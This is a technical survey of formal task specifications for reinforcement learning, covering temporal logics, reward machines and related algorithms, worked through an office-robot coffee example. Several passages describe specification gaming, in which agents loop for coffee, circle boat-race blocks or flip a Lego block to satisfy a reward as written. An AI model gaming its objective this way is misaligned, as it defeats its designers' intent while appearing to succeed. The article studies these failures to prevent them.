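# Formal task specification languages for reinforcement learning

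## What a formal task specification replaces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns to maximise the total reward. An engineer usually writes the code that computes the reward. With a formal task specification language, the engineer instead describes acceptable behaviour in a notation with a precisely defined meaning, such as a temporal logic, a finite-state machine or a small programming language, and software derives the reward from that description.

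### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that the chance of landing in the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, whatever happened before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step t is the sum of all later rewards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by the factor γ:

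G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at first, so it has to find such a policy by acting and observing the resulting states and rewards.

The reward in this model is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition. Even a very simple errand can require a reward that depends on earlier transitions too.

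### An office robot

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small test environment that researchers still use. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office building. It picks up coffee by stepping on a square with a coffee machine, and it breaks a decoration by stepping on the decoration's square. The state is only the square the robot is on. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office square without ever stepping on a decoration.

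An engineer might begin with a reward of 5 for reaching the office, which ends the run, and a penalty of 10 for each decoration. A robot that maximises this reward walks straight to the office without coffee. Arriving with coffee and arriving without it are the same transition between the same two squares, so a Markov reward must be the same for both.

The obvious repair, also giving a reward of 1 for each arrival at the coffee machine, makes it optimal for the robot to pick up coffee again and again and never deliver any. Suppose the robot has just picked up its coffee and the office is ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, going to the office has a discounted return of 5 × 0.99⁹, or about 4.6. Stepping off the machine and back on forever gives a reward of 1 every second step, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), or about 49.7.

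The engineer can raise the reward for reaching the office, but it has to exceed about 54 before delivering the coffee is worth more than looping. The threshold is about 74 if the office is forty steps away, and about 504 at ten steps if γ is 0.999. The right reward therefore depends on the floor plan and on a setting of the learning algorithm, neither of which has anything to do with what the engineer wants. Worse, the larger reward brings back the first fault. Suppose the office reward is 60 and the robot starts six steps from the machine and twelve from the office. Going by way of the machine is worth about 52.6 and going straight to the office about 53.7, so the robot leaves the coffee behind. Whenever the machine lies off the robot's shortest route to the office, every office reward large enough to stop the looping also makes the detour for coffee worth less than going straight there.

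Both faults are cases of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the objective as written in a way its designer did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected around 60 examples. In one, which resembles the coffee loop, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues blame the objective rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

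The reward for coffee in this example was meant both to state part of the task and to help the robot along by giving it some reward before the end. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, regard this mixture as the basic problem with writing rewards by hand. Adding rewards for the second purpose is called reward shaping, and it does no harm if the added rewards take a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If the coffee machine has potential 1 and every other square has potential 0, stepping onto the machine gives 0.99 and stepping off gives −1. After discounting, the two cancel,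 so the loop yields no net reward.

But shaping of this form does not change the optimal policy, which under the original reward was to walk to the office empty-handed. The designer must still state the task correctly, because the result of Ng and colleagues only ensures that shaping will not distort that statement.

The reward lacks memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a robot has to go to a place and return to where it started. The right reward in each state along the way depends on whether the robot is going out or coming back, which a function of only the current state and action can't determine. An engineer can add the missing information to the state by hand. If the office robot's state records whether it is holding coffee, a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with coffee is Markov. But every new task then needs its own additions to the state,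 such as another bit for the mail or a counter for patrolling four rooms in order. Formal specifications provide a systematic way to make these additions.

### Propositions, traces and automata

Formal task specifications are built from atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the current situation. Three are enough for the office robot: *coffee* (it is at the coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *decoration* (it is on a decoration). P denotes the set of all propositions in use.

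A labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), it takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions that now hold. Formally, it is a function L: S × A × S → 2^P, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. On the grid it is a simple look-up. On a physical robot it might be a camera and an image classifier, and such detectors make mistakes.

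A trace is the sequence of these sets over a run. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a short one. The robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps right again, and then moves down twice to reach the office. The trace is

{ }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}

with one set for the starting position and one for each of the four moves. The grid coordinates have disappeared, and what remains is the part of the history that matters for the errand. This works only if the vocabulary is rich enough. Parac and colleagues make it an explicit condition that the labels preserve enough of the history to settle the reward and whether the run is over.

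The robot that loops at the machine produces { }, {coffee}, { }, {coffee}, { }, {coffee} and so on. Anyone can see that the first trace is a success and that this one is not, so far. A finite automaton is a device for making that judgement mechanically. It has a finite set of states U, a starting state, a transition function δ: U × 2^P → U that gives the next state for each set of propositions it reads, and one or more accepting states. It reads the trace one set at a time, and it accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Four states are enough for the office robot, as in the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for this task in 2018:

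| Current state | reads *coffee* | reads *office* | reads *decoration* | reads none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Has coffee | No coffee yet | Failed | No coffee yet |
| Has coffee | Has coffee | Done | Failed | Has coffee |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On the successful trace, the automaton stays in "No coffee yet" for the first set, moves to "Has coffee" on the second, stays there for two steps, and ends in "Done". On the looping trace, it moves to "Has coffee" once and stays there however often the robot returns to the machine. If the robot goes straight to the office, the automaton never leaves "No coffee yet". Parac and colleagues sort traces in a similar way: a goal trace has achieved the task, a dead-end trace has ended without achieving it, and an incomplete trace has neither achieved the task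 nor ended.

Some tasks never end. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to keep visiting two offices for as long as it runs. A finite automaton can handle this too, with a different acceptance rule. It accepts an infinite trace if the trace takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the two offices, and the automaton returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both.

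### The proposal

With a formal specification, the engineer states which runs are acceptable and which are not, and a procedure produces the reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues write the specification as a function that gives 1 to a run that solves the task and 0 to any other. In their formulation, the agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest probability of getting a 1. If a policy delivers the coffee with every decoration intact on nine runs out of ten, its satisfaction probability is 0.9.

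For the office robot, the procedure can simply give a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters "Done" and 0 otherwise. This fixes both earlier faults, because the robot gets no reward for looping at the coffee machine or for arriving at the office without coffee. The engineer also doesn't have to choose the relative sizes of different rewards. The reward still depends on history if the agent's state is only the robot's square, but Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that it is Markov once that state also includes the automaton's state. The automaton's state records whether the robot is holding coffee, so the engineer doesn't have to add a bit for it.

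Advocates claim that formal specifications are easier to state correctly than rewards, easier to check, and easier to learn from. Papers often conflate these claims in their opening paragraphs, but they are quite different, and evidence for one gives little support to the other two.

The first argument for formal specifications is that they make tasks easier to state correctly. Jothimurugan and colleagues call logical specifications more intuitive and more precise than reward functions, and note that an engineer can easily combine simple ones into complex ones. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, add that many different rewards can encode one task, that the choice among them can greatly affect the result, and that several objectives are hard to balance in a single number. The office robot example gives these points some support,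 but the arguments rest on examples in which the author already knows the right specification. To support the claim properly, someone would have to watch people write specifications and rewards for the same tasks and count the errors.

A formal specification can also describe the wrong task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over. An engineer who turned "the bottom face of the red block is high" into an atomic proposition and required a trace in which it becomes true would get the same result. Similarly, the coffee automaton accepts a run in which the robot wanders for an hour and delivers the coffee cold, and a run in which it knocks over a member of staff, because its propositions do not cover time or people. Ambadkar (2026),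 in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, presents specifications as a principled alternative to rewards that agents can hack, but also names coarse and under-specified formulas as a frequent limit on their practical use.

The case for easier checking is stronger, at least in part. An engineer can check whether a trace satisfies an automaton by following the table. A return is much harder to interpret. Under the hand-written reward that gives 60 at the office, a robot that tramples a decoration on its way still earns a far higher return than one that stays put. Manganaris and colleagues describe how model checking, a technique from software engineering, goes further and explores every possible execution of a system. It either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns one that does not. But model checking requires a model of the system, and reinforcement learning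 assumes that the agent has no model of its environment. Without one, an engineer can check only the runs that the robot has already made.

Passing a check also gives the engineer less information than it seems to. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines which clauses of a specification affected the agent's learned policy, and in its running example the relevant clauses differ between two equally successful paths. In the office, a robot whose route never goes near a decoration satisfies "never step on a decoration" without having learned anything about decorations. If a decoration is then moved into the corridor, the earlier passes don't show what the robot will do. All such checks also compare behaviour with the specification as written, so they cannot reveal that the engineer forgot about the staff.

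The third claim, about learning, is the easiest to test, because researchers can train agents and count steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that engineers usually give the agent its reward function as a black box, which the agent can query for the current reward but cannot inspect. Someone had to program that function anyway, so there is little reason to hide it. An agent with access to the automaton can use the errand's two-stage structure to practise each stage separately. In the paper's experiments, agents that exploited this structure learned from fewer interactions.

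However, the benefit comes from the structure a specification exposes, not from its yes-or-no verdict, which if anything makes learning harder. A robot that earns 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise gets no feedback until it happens to reach the coffee machine and then the office without touching a decoration. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) identifies this sparseness of reward as what makes learning from formal specifications difficult, and Jothimurugan and colleagues warn that it gets worse as specifications grow more complex. The hand-written reward for getting coffee was a clumsy solution to this problem. A procedure that derives rewards from specifications has to find a better one without bringing back the loop at the coffee machine.

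## Linear temporal logic and its earlier use in planning and controller synthesis

The office robot's automaton takes a table of four rows, and a longer errand would need a bigger one. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the same task in one line. LTL grew out of Pnueli's (1977) proposal, in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, to use reasoning about time to verify programs, especially concurrent ones, whose parts run side by side. Many such programs, like operating systems, are supposed to run forever. They have no final output to check, so a statement of correct behaviour has to cover the whole infinite run.

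### Grammar and meaning

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the grammar in one line, where a is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | G φ | F φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The temporal operators are X (next), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). To define them, let w be an infinite trace, w[i] the set of propositions true at position i (counting from 0), and w[i:] the trace from position i onwards.

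- w satisfies a if a is in w[0].
- w satisfies X φ if w[1:] satisfies φ.
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is a position j such that w[j:] satisfies ψ, and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k before j.
- F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

Take the robot's successful run, and suppose that it stays at the office forever after it arrives. The trace is { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, {office}, and so on. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) means that the robot visits the coffee machine at some point and is at the office then or later. To evaluate it, work outwards from the smallest part, marking where each part is true:

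| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | no | yes | no | no | no |
| office | no | no | no | no | yes |
| F office | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| coffee ∧ F office | no | yes | no | no | no |
| F(coffee ∧ F office) | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, so this trace satisfies the formula. The formula is false from position 2 onwards, even though the robot already has its coffee, because LTL's operators do not refer to earlier positions.

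The second formula, ¬office U coffee, means that the robot stays away from the office until it reaches the coffee machine. The trace also satisfies this formula at position 0, with j = 1, because *coffee* is true at position 1 and *office* is false at position 0, the only earlier position. The formula is false at position 2, even though the robot is not at the office then, because "until" requires its second part to become true eventually and the robot never returns to the coffee machine.

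The whole errand can be written as F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. This formula is slightly stricter than the automaton in the table, which forbids decorations only until the robot has delivered the coffee.

### Satisfaction probability

With an LTL formula φ as the specification, the objective is still to maximise the satisfaction probability, which Yang and colleagues write for a policy π as

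V(π) = Pr( L(w) satisfies φ ), where L is the labelling function and w is a run of π

In general, a policy needs memory to maximise it. The office robot, for example, has to leave the same corridor square in different directions depending on whether it already has coffee.

Unlike a discounted return, satisfaction probability does not penalize delay. If the direct corridor carries a 2% chance of slipping onto a decoration and a detour ten times as long carries none, the optimal policy takes the detour. Satisfaction probability also gives no credit for partial success, so it can rank all policies equally. Suppose that the robot has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping onto a decoration at every step, whatever it does. Its chance of having avoided every decoration is at most 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000. Over an infinite run the chance is zero, so under G ¬decoration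 every policy is equally good, including one that deliberately steps on decorations.

### How much of a run settles a formula

That last problem arises because G ¬decoration covers infinitely many steps. In 1987, Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into classes according to how a trace's prefixes (its finite beginnings) determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. In the definitions that Yang and colleagues use, each class above the finitary one has a test that labels every prefix good or bad.

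| Class | A trace satisfies the formula if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps do, for some fixed H | ¬decoration ∧ X ¬decoration |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is good | F office |
| Safety | every prefix is good | G ¬decoration |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are good | G F office |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are good | F G office |

An observer can confirm a guarantee formula such as "eventually reach the office" in finite time but may never refute it, since the robot might still get there later. A single broken decoration refutes a safety formula such as "never break a decoration", but no finite run confirms it. Finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes. They tend to be long because LTL has no counter, so "no decoration for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

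G F office means that the robot is at the office infinitely often, which no finite run can confirm or refute. F G office means that from some point on the robot never leaves the office. A robot that goes back and forth between the office and the corridor forever satisfies G F office but not F G office. Standard control problems also fall into different classes. Yang and colleagues write balancing a pole on a cart as G up, driving a car up to a goal as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as F G up.

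Combining guarantee and safety formulas gives a wider class called obligation, which includes the coffee errand. Combining recurrence and persistence formulas gives the widest class, reactivity, which includes all of LTL.

### Traces that end

Most training runs and errands end, so their traces are finite. Researchers in planning and business-process modelling had applied LTL to finite traces for years, with little discussion of how this changes its semantics. De Giacomo and Vardi examined the changes in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The finite-trace version, LTLf, has the same syntax as LTL, but "eventually" means at or before the last position, "always" means up to and including the last position, and X φ is true only if there is a next position and φ is true there.

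Many formulas keep roughly the same meaning on finite traces, but G F office does not. At the last position, F office is true only if the robot is at the office at that moment, and in that case it is true at every earlier position as well. So G F office means only that the run ends at the office, and F G office means the same. A robot that visits the office fifty times but stops in the corridor violates both formulas, while one that first reaches the office on its last step satisfies them. The specification for patrolling two offices, G F office1 ∧ G F office2, becomes impossible to satisfy because the robot would have to finish in two places at once. G(request → F delivered) is still useful, since it means that a delivery follows every request before the run ends.

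On finite traces, "next" also has two versions, which differ at the last position. Consider the rule that the robot must leave the coffee machine straight after reaching it, G(coffee → X ¬coffee), and the run { }, {coffee}, which ends as the robot arrives. The strong next, X, requires a next position to exist, so X ¬coffee is false at the end and the run breaks the rule. The weak next, which can be written as ¬X¬φ, is true if φ holds at the next position or if there isn't one, so under it the run passes. The two versions agree on infinite traces but often differ in reinforcement learning, because a time limit may cut a run off at any step. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the robot should fail for something it had no time to do.

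LTLf also can't express properties that require counting in cycles, such as "the trace has an even number of positions", although a two-state automaton can check this one. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore proposed a more expressive language, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. A regular expression ρ describes a stretch of the trace, using sequence (;), choice (+) and repetition (*). The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch starting now matches ρ and φ holds where it ends. The formula [ρ]φ requires φ to hold at the end of every such stretch. "Eventually φ" becomes ⟨true*⟩φ and "always φ" becomes [true*]φ. The formula ⟨(true; true)*⟩office means that the robot is at the office at some even-numbered position, which no LTLf formula can express.

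LDLf can describe every set of finite traces that a finite automaton can recognise. Despite this extra expressive power, deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete in LDLf, as it is in LTL and LTLf. Plain regular expressions can describe the same sets of traces as LDLf, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", which makes them awkward for listing requirements.

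### From goals to rewards

In classical planning, a designer lists each action's preconditions and effects, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. In the 1990s Bacchus and Kabanza, among others, replaced the goal state with a temporal formula, so that a planner could search for a plan that met conditions along the way. De Giacomo and Vardi show that an entire planning problem can be written in LTLf. The formula G(X pickup → at_machine), for example, means that a pick-up can come next only if the robot is at the machine now. Other formulas state what each action changes and that everything else stays as it was. Any trace that satisfies all these formulas and the goal is a valid plan.

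A plan of this kind assumes that each action's effect is certain and that the goal is either achieved or not. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) drops both assumptions. It uses MDPs and assigns a reward to each of several temporal formulas. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the formulas that are true of its history so far. Since a reward should depend on what has already happened, the formulas use the past-time operators *previously*, *once* (at some time up to now), *always in the past* and *since*.

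They found that "achieve G" has several reasonable translations, and the differences matter for the office robot. Let the goal be getting coffee.

| Reward formula | When it pays |
|---|---|
| coffee | on every step at the machine |
| coffee ∧ ¬previously once coffee | on the first visit only |
| once coffee | on every step from the first visit on |
| coffee ∧ ¬(coffee in the last k steps) | on visits more than k steps after the previous one |

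The bare formula *coffee* produces the same loop as the hand-written reward. A temporal language makes it easy to write a version that gives the reward only once, but an engineer still has to notice that it is needed. Bacchus and colleagues also show how to reward speed, which a single satisfaction probability does not measure. They attach separate rewards to answering a request within one, two and three steps, so an agent that answers in one step receives all three, while one that takes three steps receives only the last.

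Bacchus and colleagues automated the process of adding enough history to the state to make such rewards Markov. Their algorithm works backwards from each reward formula to find what must have been true one step earlier, and it labels each state with the facts about the past that could still affect a reward. For example, in a world with two propositions, four states and every move possible, the algorithm turns the four states into twelve when the reward is for being at one place exactly two steps after being at another. For n steps instead of two, the number of labels can reach 2^n. No method can avoid this growth, because an optimal policy may depend on what was true at each of the last n steps.

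### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller that satisfies a temporal formula whatever the modelled environment does, whereas a verifier checks a program that someone has already written. The environment controls some propositions, such as whether a visitor rings the bell, and the controller sets others, such as whether the door opens.

This is harder than finding one satisfying trace. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, separates contradictory specifications from consistent ones that would require clairvoyance. For example, many traces satisfy "Open the door now exactly if someone rings at the next step", but no controller can guarantee it without knowing the future. Pnueli credits Rosner with insisting that a controller should work against every possible environment, including a hostile one.

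Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. One exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves at each step, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. Ignoring constants, the time grows like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and over 4 billion for n = 5. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives this result as one reason why synthesis tools arrived so much later than model-checking tools. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, prove that synthesis from LTLf and LDLf, the finite-trace versions, is just as hard in the worst case. But the finite-trace problem reduces to a game on an ordinary finite automaton, and making that automaton deterministic is much more manageable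 in practice.

The field revived when researchers found fragments of LTL with cheaper synthesis. The best known in robotics is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Its specifications have the form "if the environment keeps its side, the controller keeps its own":

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

Both sides can also include starting conditions and rules about single steps. For the office robot, the assumption might be that someone refills the coffee machine infinitely often, and the guarantee that the robot delivers coffee infinitely often. Synthesis from specifications of this form takes time polynomial in the number of joint states of the robot and its environment, although that number grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used GR(1) for mobile robots. They divided the floor into regions, synthesised a controller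 that chose the next region in response to the robot's sensors, and used conventional motion controllers to drive between neighbouring regions. One risk of the if-then form is that a controller can also satisfy it by making the assumption false.

### Doing without the model

All of these methods start from a model of the environment. A planner needs the effects of each action, and GR(1) needs a map of the regions as well as assumptions about possible sensor readings. The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues needs only the possible transitions to label the states, but computing the best policy afterwards requires the transition probabilities.

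*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes synthesis from reinforcement learning by whether the probabilities are known. Synthesis for MDPs assumes that they are known in advance. A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs only a simulator, or the real robot, that it can reset to the start and use to try actions and observe the results. This makes learning possible where nobody can write down the model, but it also removes the basis for the synthesiser's guarantee, which depends on the model being accurate. If the office floor is slippery and the model leaves that out, a controller that is correct for every modelled environment can still break a decoration.

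In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) brought the older work close to a form that reinforcement learning could use. Like Bacchus and colleagues, they give a reward for each formula that the history so far satisfies, but they write the formulas in LDLf, which is strictly more expressive than the 1996 language. In one example, a physician repeatedly checks a patient and then updates the record, and uploads the records every so often and always at the end. In LDLf, this is written ⟨((check; update)*; upload)*⟩end, where *end* marks the end of the trace. LTLf needs five clauses to express the same behavior, and may not be able to express it if the activities can overlap.

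Evaluating a forward-looking formula on every partial history can reward an agent for doing nothing. G(request → F delivered) is true whenever no request is outstanding, so a robot in an office where nobody wants coffee collects the reward at every step. To reward deliveries themselves, the engineer has to write a formula that becomes true only at the moment of delivery. Brafman and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards only complete runs, in which the agent chooses when to stop. In that variant, the robot could stop before anyone asks for coffee and collect the full reward.

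They make the rewards Markov by combining the MDP with one finite automaton for each formula. If each automaton is as small as possible and the original MDP has no redundant states, the combined model is also as small as possible. A new formula only adds one automaton. An automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, though it is usually manageable. The backward-looking operators that Bacchus and colleagues chose later turned out to help here. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reports that converting formulas about the past into automata takes exponentially less computation than converting formulas about the future.

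Brafman and colleagues still assumed a known MDP and left reinforcement learning to future work. But their automata change state only in response to labels the agent observes, so the agent can track them without knowing the transition probabilities. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) relies on the same property. Its method generates rewards from a graded version of LTLf, works with any learning algorithm, and needs only a labelling function from the environment.

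## Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at every step. An LTL formula only separates traces that satisfy it from those that do not, but a reward machine can also reward some behaviours more than others. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, together with the office robot example, and refined the definition in their 2020 paper.

### Definition

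In the 2020 version, a reward machine over a set of propositions P is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the run. It can be empty.
- δ_u: U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next machine state for each set of propositions.
- δ_r gives the reward. In a *simple* reward machine it is a function U × 2^P → ℝ, so each machine state and set of propositions has a number. In the general form it assigns each machine state a whole reward function over S × A × S.

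The office robot's four-state automaton needs few changes to become a reward machine. "No coffee yet" is u₀, "Has coffee" is u₁, and "Done" and "Failed" become terminal states. The move from u₁ to "Done" gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The robot's successful trace then runs as follows:

| Machine reads | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
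| {coffee} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| {office} | u₁ | Done | 1 |

Other machines give rewards along the way or never stop. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses a three-leg tour of the office that gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing the legs in order. A machine for patrolling four rooms has four states in a cycle, gives a reward of 1 for each completed round and has no terminal state. The general form is useful when the reward also depends on physical details, such as a small penalty for the force a robot applies to its joints.

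A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can express a reward that depends on history, as long as the reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot reward an agent for visiting the mail room exactly as many times as the coffee machine.

### Why the reward becomes Markov

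Combining the environment with the machine gives a product MDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩. Until the machine reaches a terminal state, the transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Given s, u, a and s′, the labelling function determines which propositions are true, and the machine determines the reward and the next machine state, regardless of what happened earlier. Stepping from the corridor into the office is one transition on the grid, but it corresponds to two different transitions in the product. The transition from ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ earns 0, and the one from ⟨corridor, u₁⟩ earns 1.

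Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore work on the product. As *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes, an optimal policy for discounted rewards needs no memory beyond the product state. But the product has more states than the environment alone. For example, a grid of 100 squares and a machine with two ordinary states give 200 product states, and an algorithm that ignores the machine's structure has to learn about each one separately.

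### Learning faster by using the structure

The algorithms that avoid this waste build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate partway towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. On the product, the estimate is q(s, u, a), and each step updates one entry.

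QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), from the 2018 paper, keeps a separate value function q_u for each machine state u and updates all of them after every step. It can do this because a step's labels don't depend on the machine state, so the agent can work out what the reward and next machine state would have been from any u. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves them halfway to their targets, and the robot enters the office without coffee. The estimate for this step stays at 0 under u₀ but rises to 0.5 under u₁, so the robot has learned something about delivering coffee before ever finding any.

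Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) applies the same idea to the training data. It turns each real step into one experience per machine state, each with its own reward and next machine state, and passes them all to an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. If the values are stored in a table, CRM and QRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. This makes CRM much easier to add to existing software.

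Both methods converge to an optimal policy in the tabular case, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Relabelling preserves this guarantee because it changes only the machine state. The probability of reaching s′ depends only on s and a, so each relabelled experience still occurs with the right probability. The guarantee does not hold when a neural network replaces the table.

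The hierarchical variant, HRM, can fail to find the optimal policy even in the tabular case. It learns a separate policy, called an option, for each edge of the reward machine, such as the edge from u₀ to u₁, and gives that option a bonus for completing the transition. A higher-level policy learns which option to run next. Each option therefore learns to finish its own stage as quickly as possible, regardless of the effect on the next stage. Suppose that one coffee machine is three steps from the agent and twelve from the office, while another is five steps from the agent and four from the office. The option for getting coffee leads the agent to the nearer machine, so delivering coffee to the office takes fifteen steps instead of nine.

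A fourth method computes reward shaping from the machine. It calculates the best return v(u) from each machine state as if the agent could choose which propositions come true, and uses −v(u) as that state's potential. With γ = 0.9, the office machine has potentials of −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the terminal states. This shaping cannot change which policies are optimal, by the result of Ng and colleagues.

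However, the individual shaping rewards could mislead a robot that has barely begun to learn. A step that changes nothing earns 0.09 before the robot has coffee and 0.1 afterwards, while breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out this difference and explain that they cannot lower the potential of the bad ending, because the theory requires all terminal states to have the same potential. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.9 whether the robot breaks a decoration at once, wanders forever or delivers the coffee, and only delivery adds the real reward.

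Adding rewards without changing the optimal policy does not guarantee that an agent will learn that policy. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained six kinds of network to find and remember an invisible path through a grid. The networks succeeded in 6% to 20% of test runs when the only reward was for finishing. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path left the optimal policy unchanged, but success fell to zero for all six. Rewarding progress along the path raised one network's success from 16% to 75%, while equally frequent rewards for re-entering known squares cut it to 7%. The study did not test machine-based shaping, because the agents had no access to a machine state and the added rewards were not potential-based. The results do suggest that which transitions are rewarded matters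 more than how many.

### The original experiments and newer comparisons

The 2018 experiments covered four office tasks, ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, and ten tasks in "water world", a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch in certain orders. The baselines were ordinary Q-learning and two hierarchical methods. All three received the machine state as input, so the comparison tested whether using the machine's structure helps beyond the memory that the state provides.

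In the office world, QRM soon learned an optimal policy for every task. The hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training. QRM also did best in the other two worlds, including water world, where it used neural networks and was not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The scores were discounted returns with γ = 0.9, which exaggerates the gap between QRM and the hierarchical methods. According to the 2020 paper, a policy that takes 104 steps where 100 would do scores only 0.66 on this measure, but 0.96 when measured by average reward per step.

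The 2020 paper switched to average reward per step and added single-task experiments, because the 2018 results had led some readers to think that QRM helped only with several tasks at once. CRM ended with the best policy in all experiments but one. HRM tended to learn faster at first but settle on a worse policy. Machine-based shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones.

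CRM and HRM each did better on one of two tasks with a simulated running robot. In the first, the robot had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six, because HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The second task was a straight run past several markers, with a reward only at the last one. HRM did best, finishing in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable. Relabelling helps only if a step taken in one machine state would have earned a reward in another, and a robot that never gets near the last marker produces no such step.

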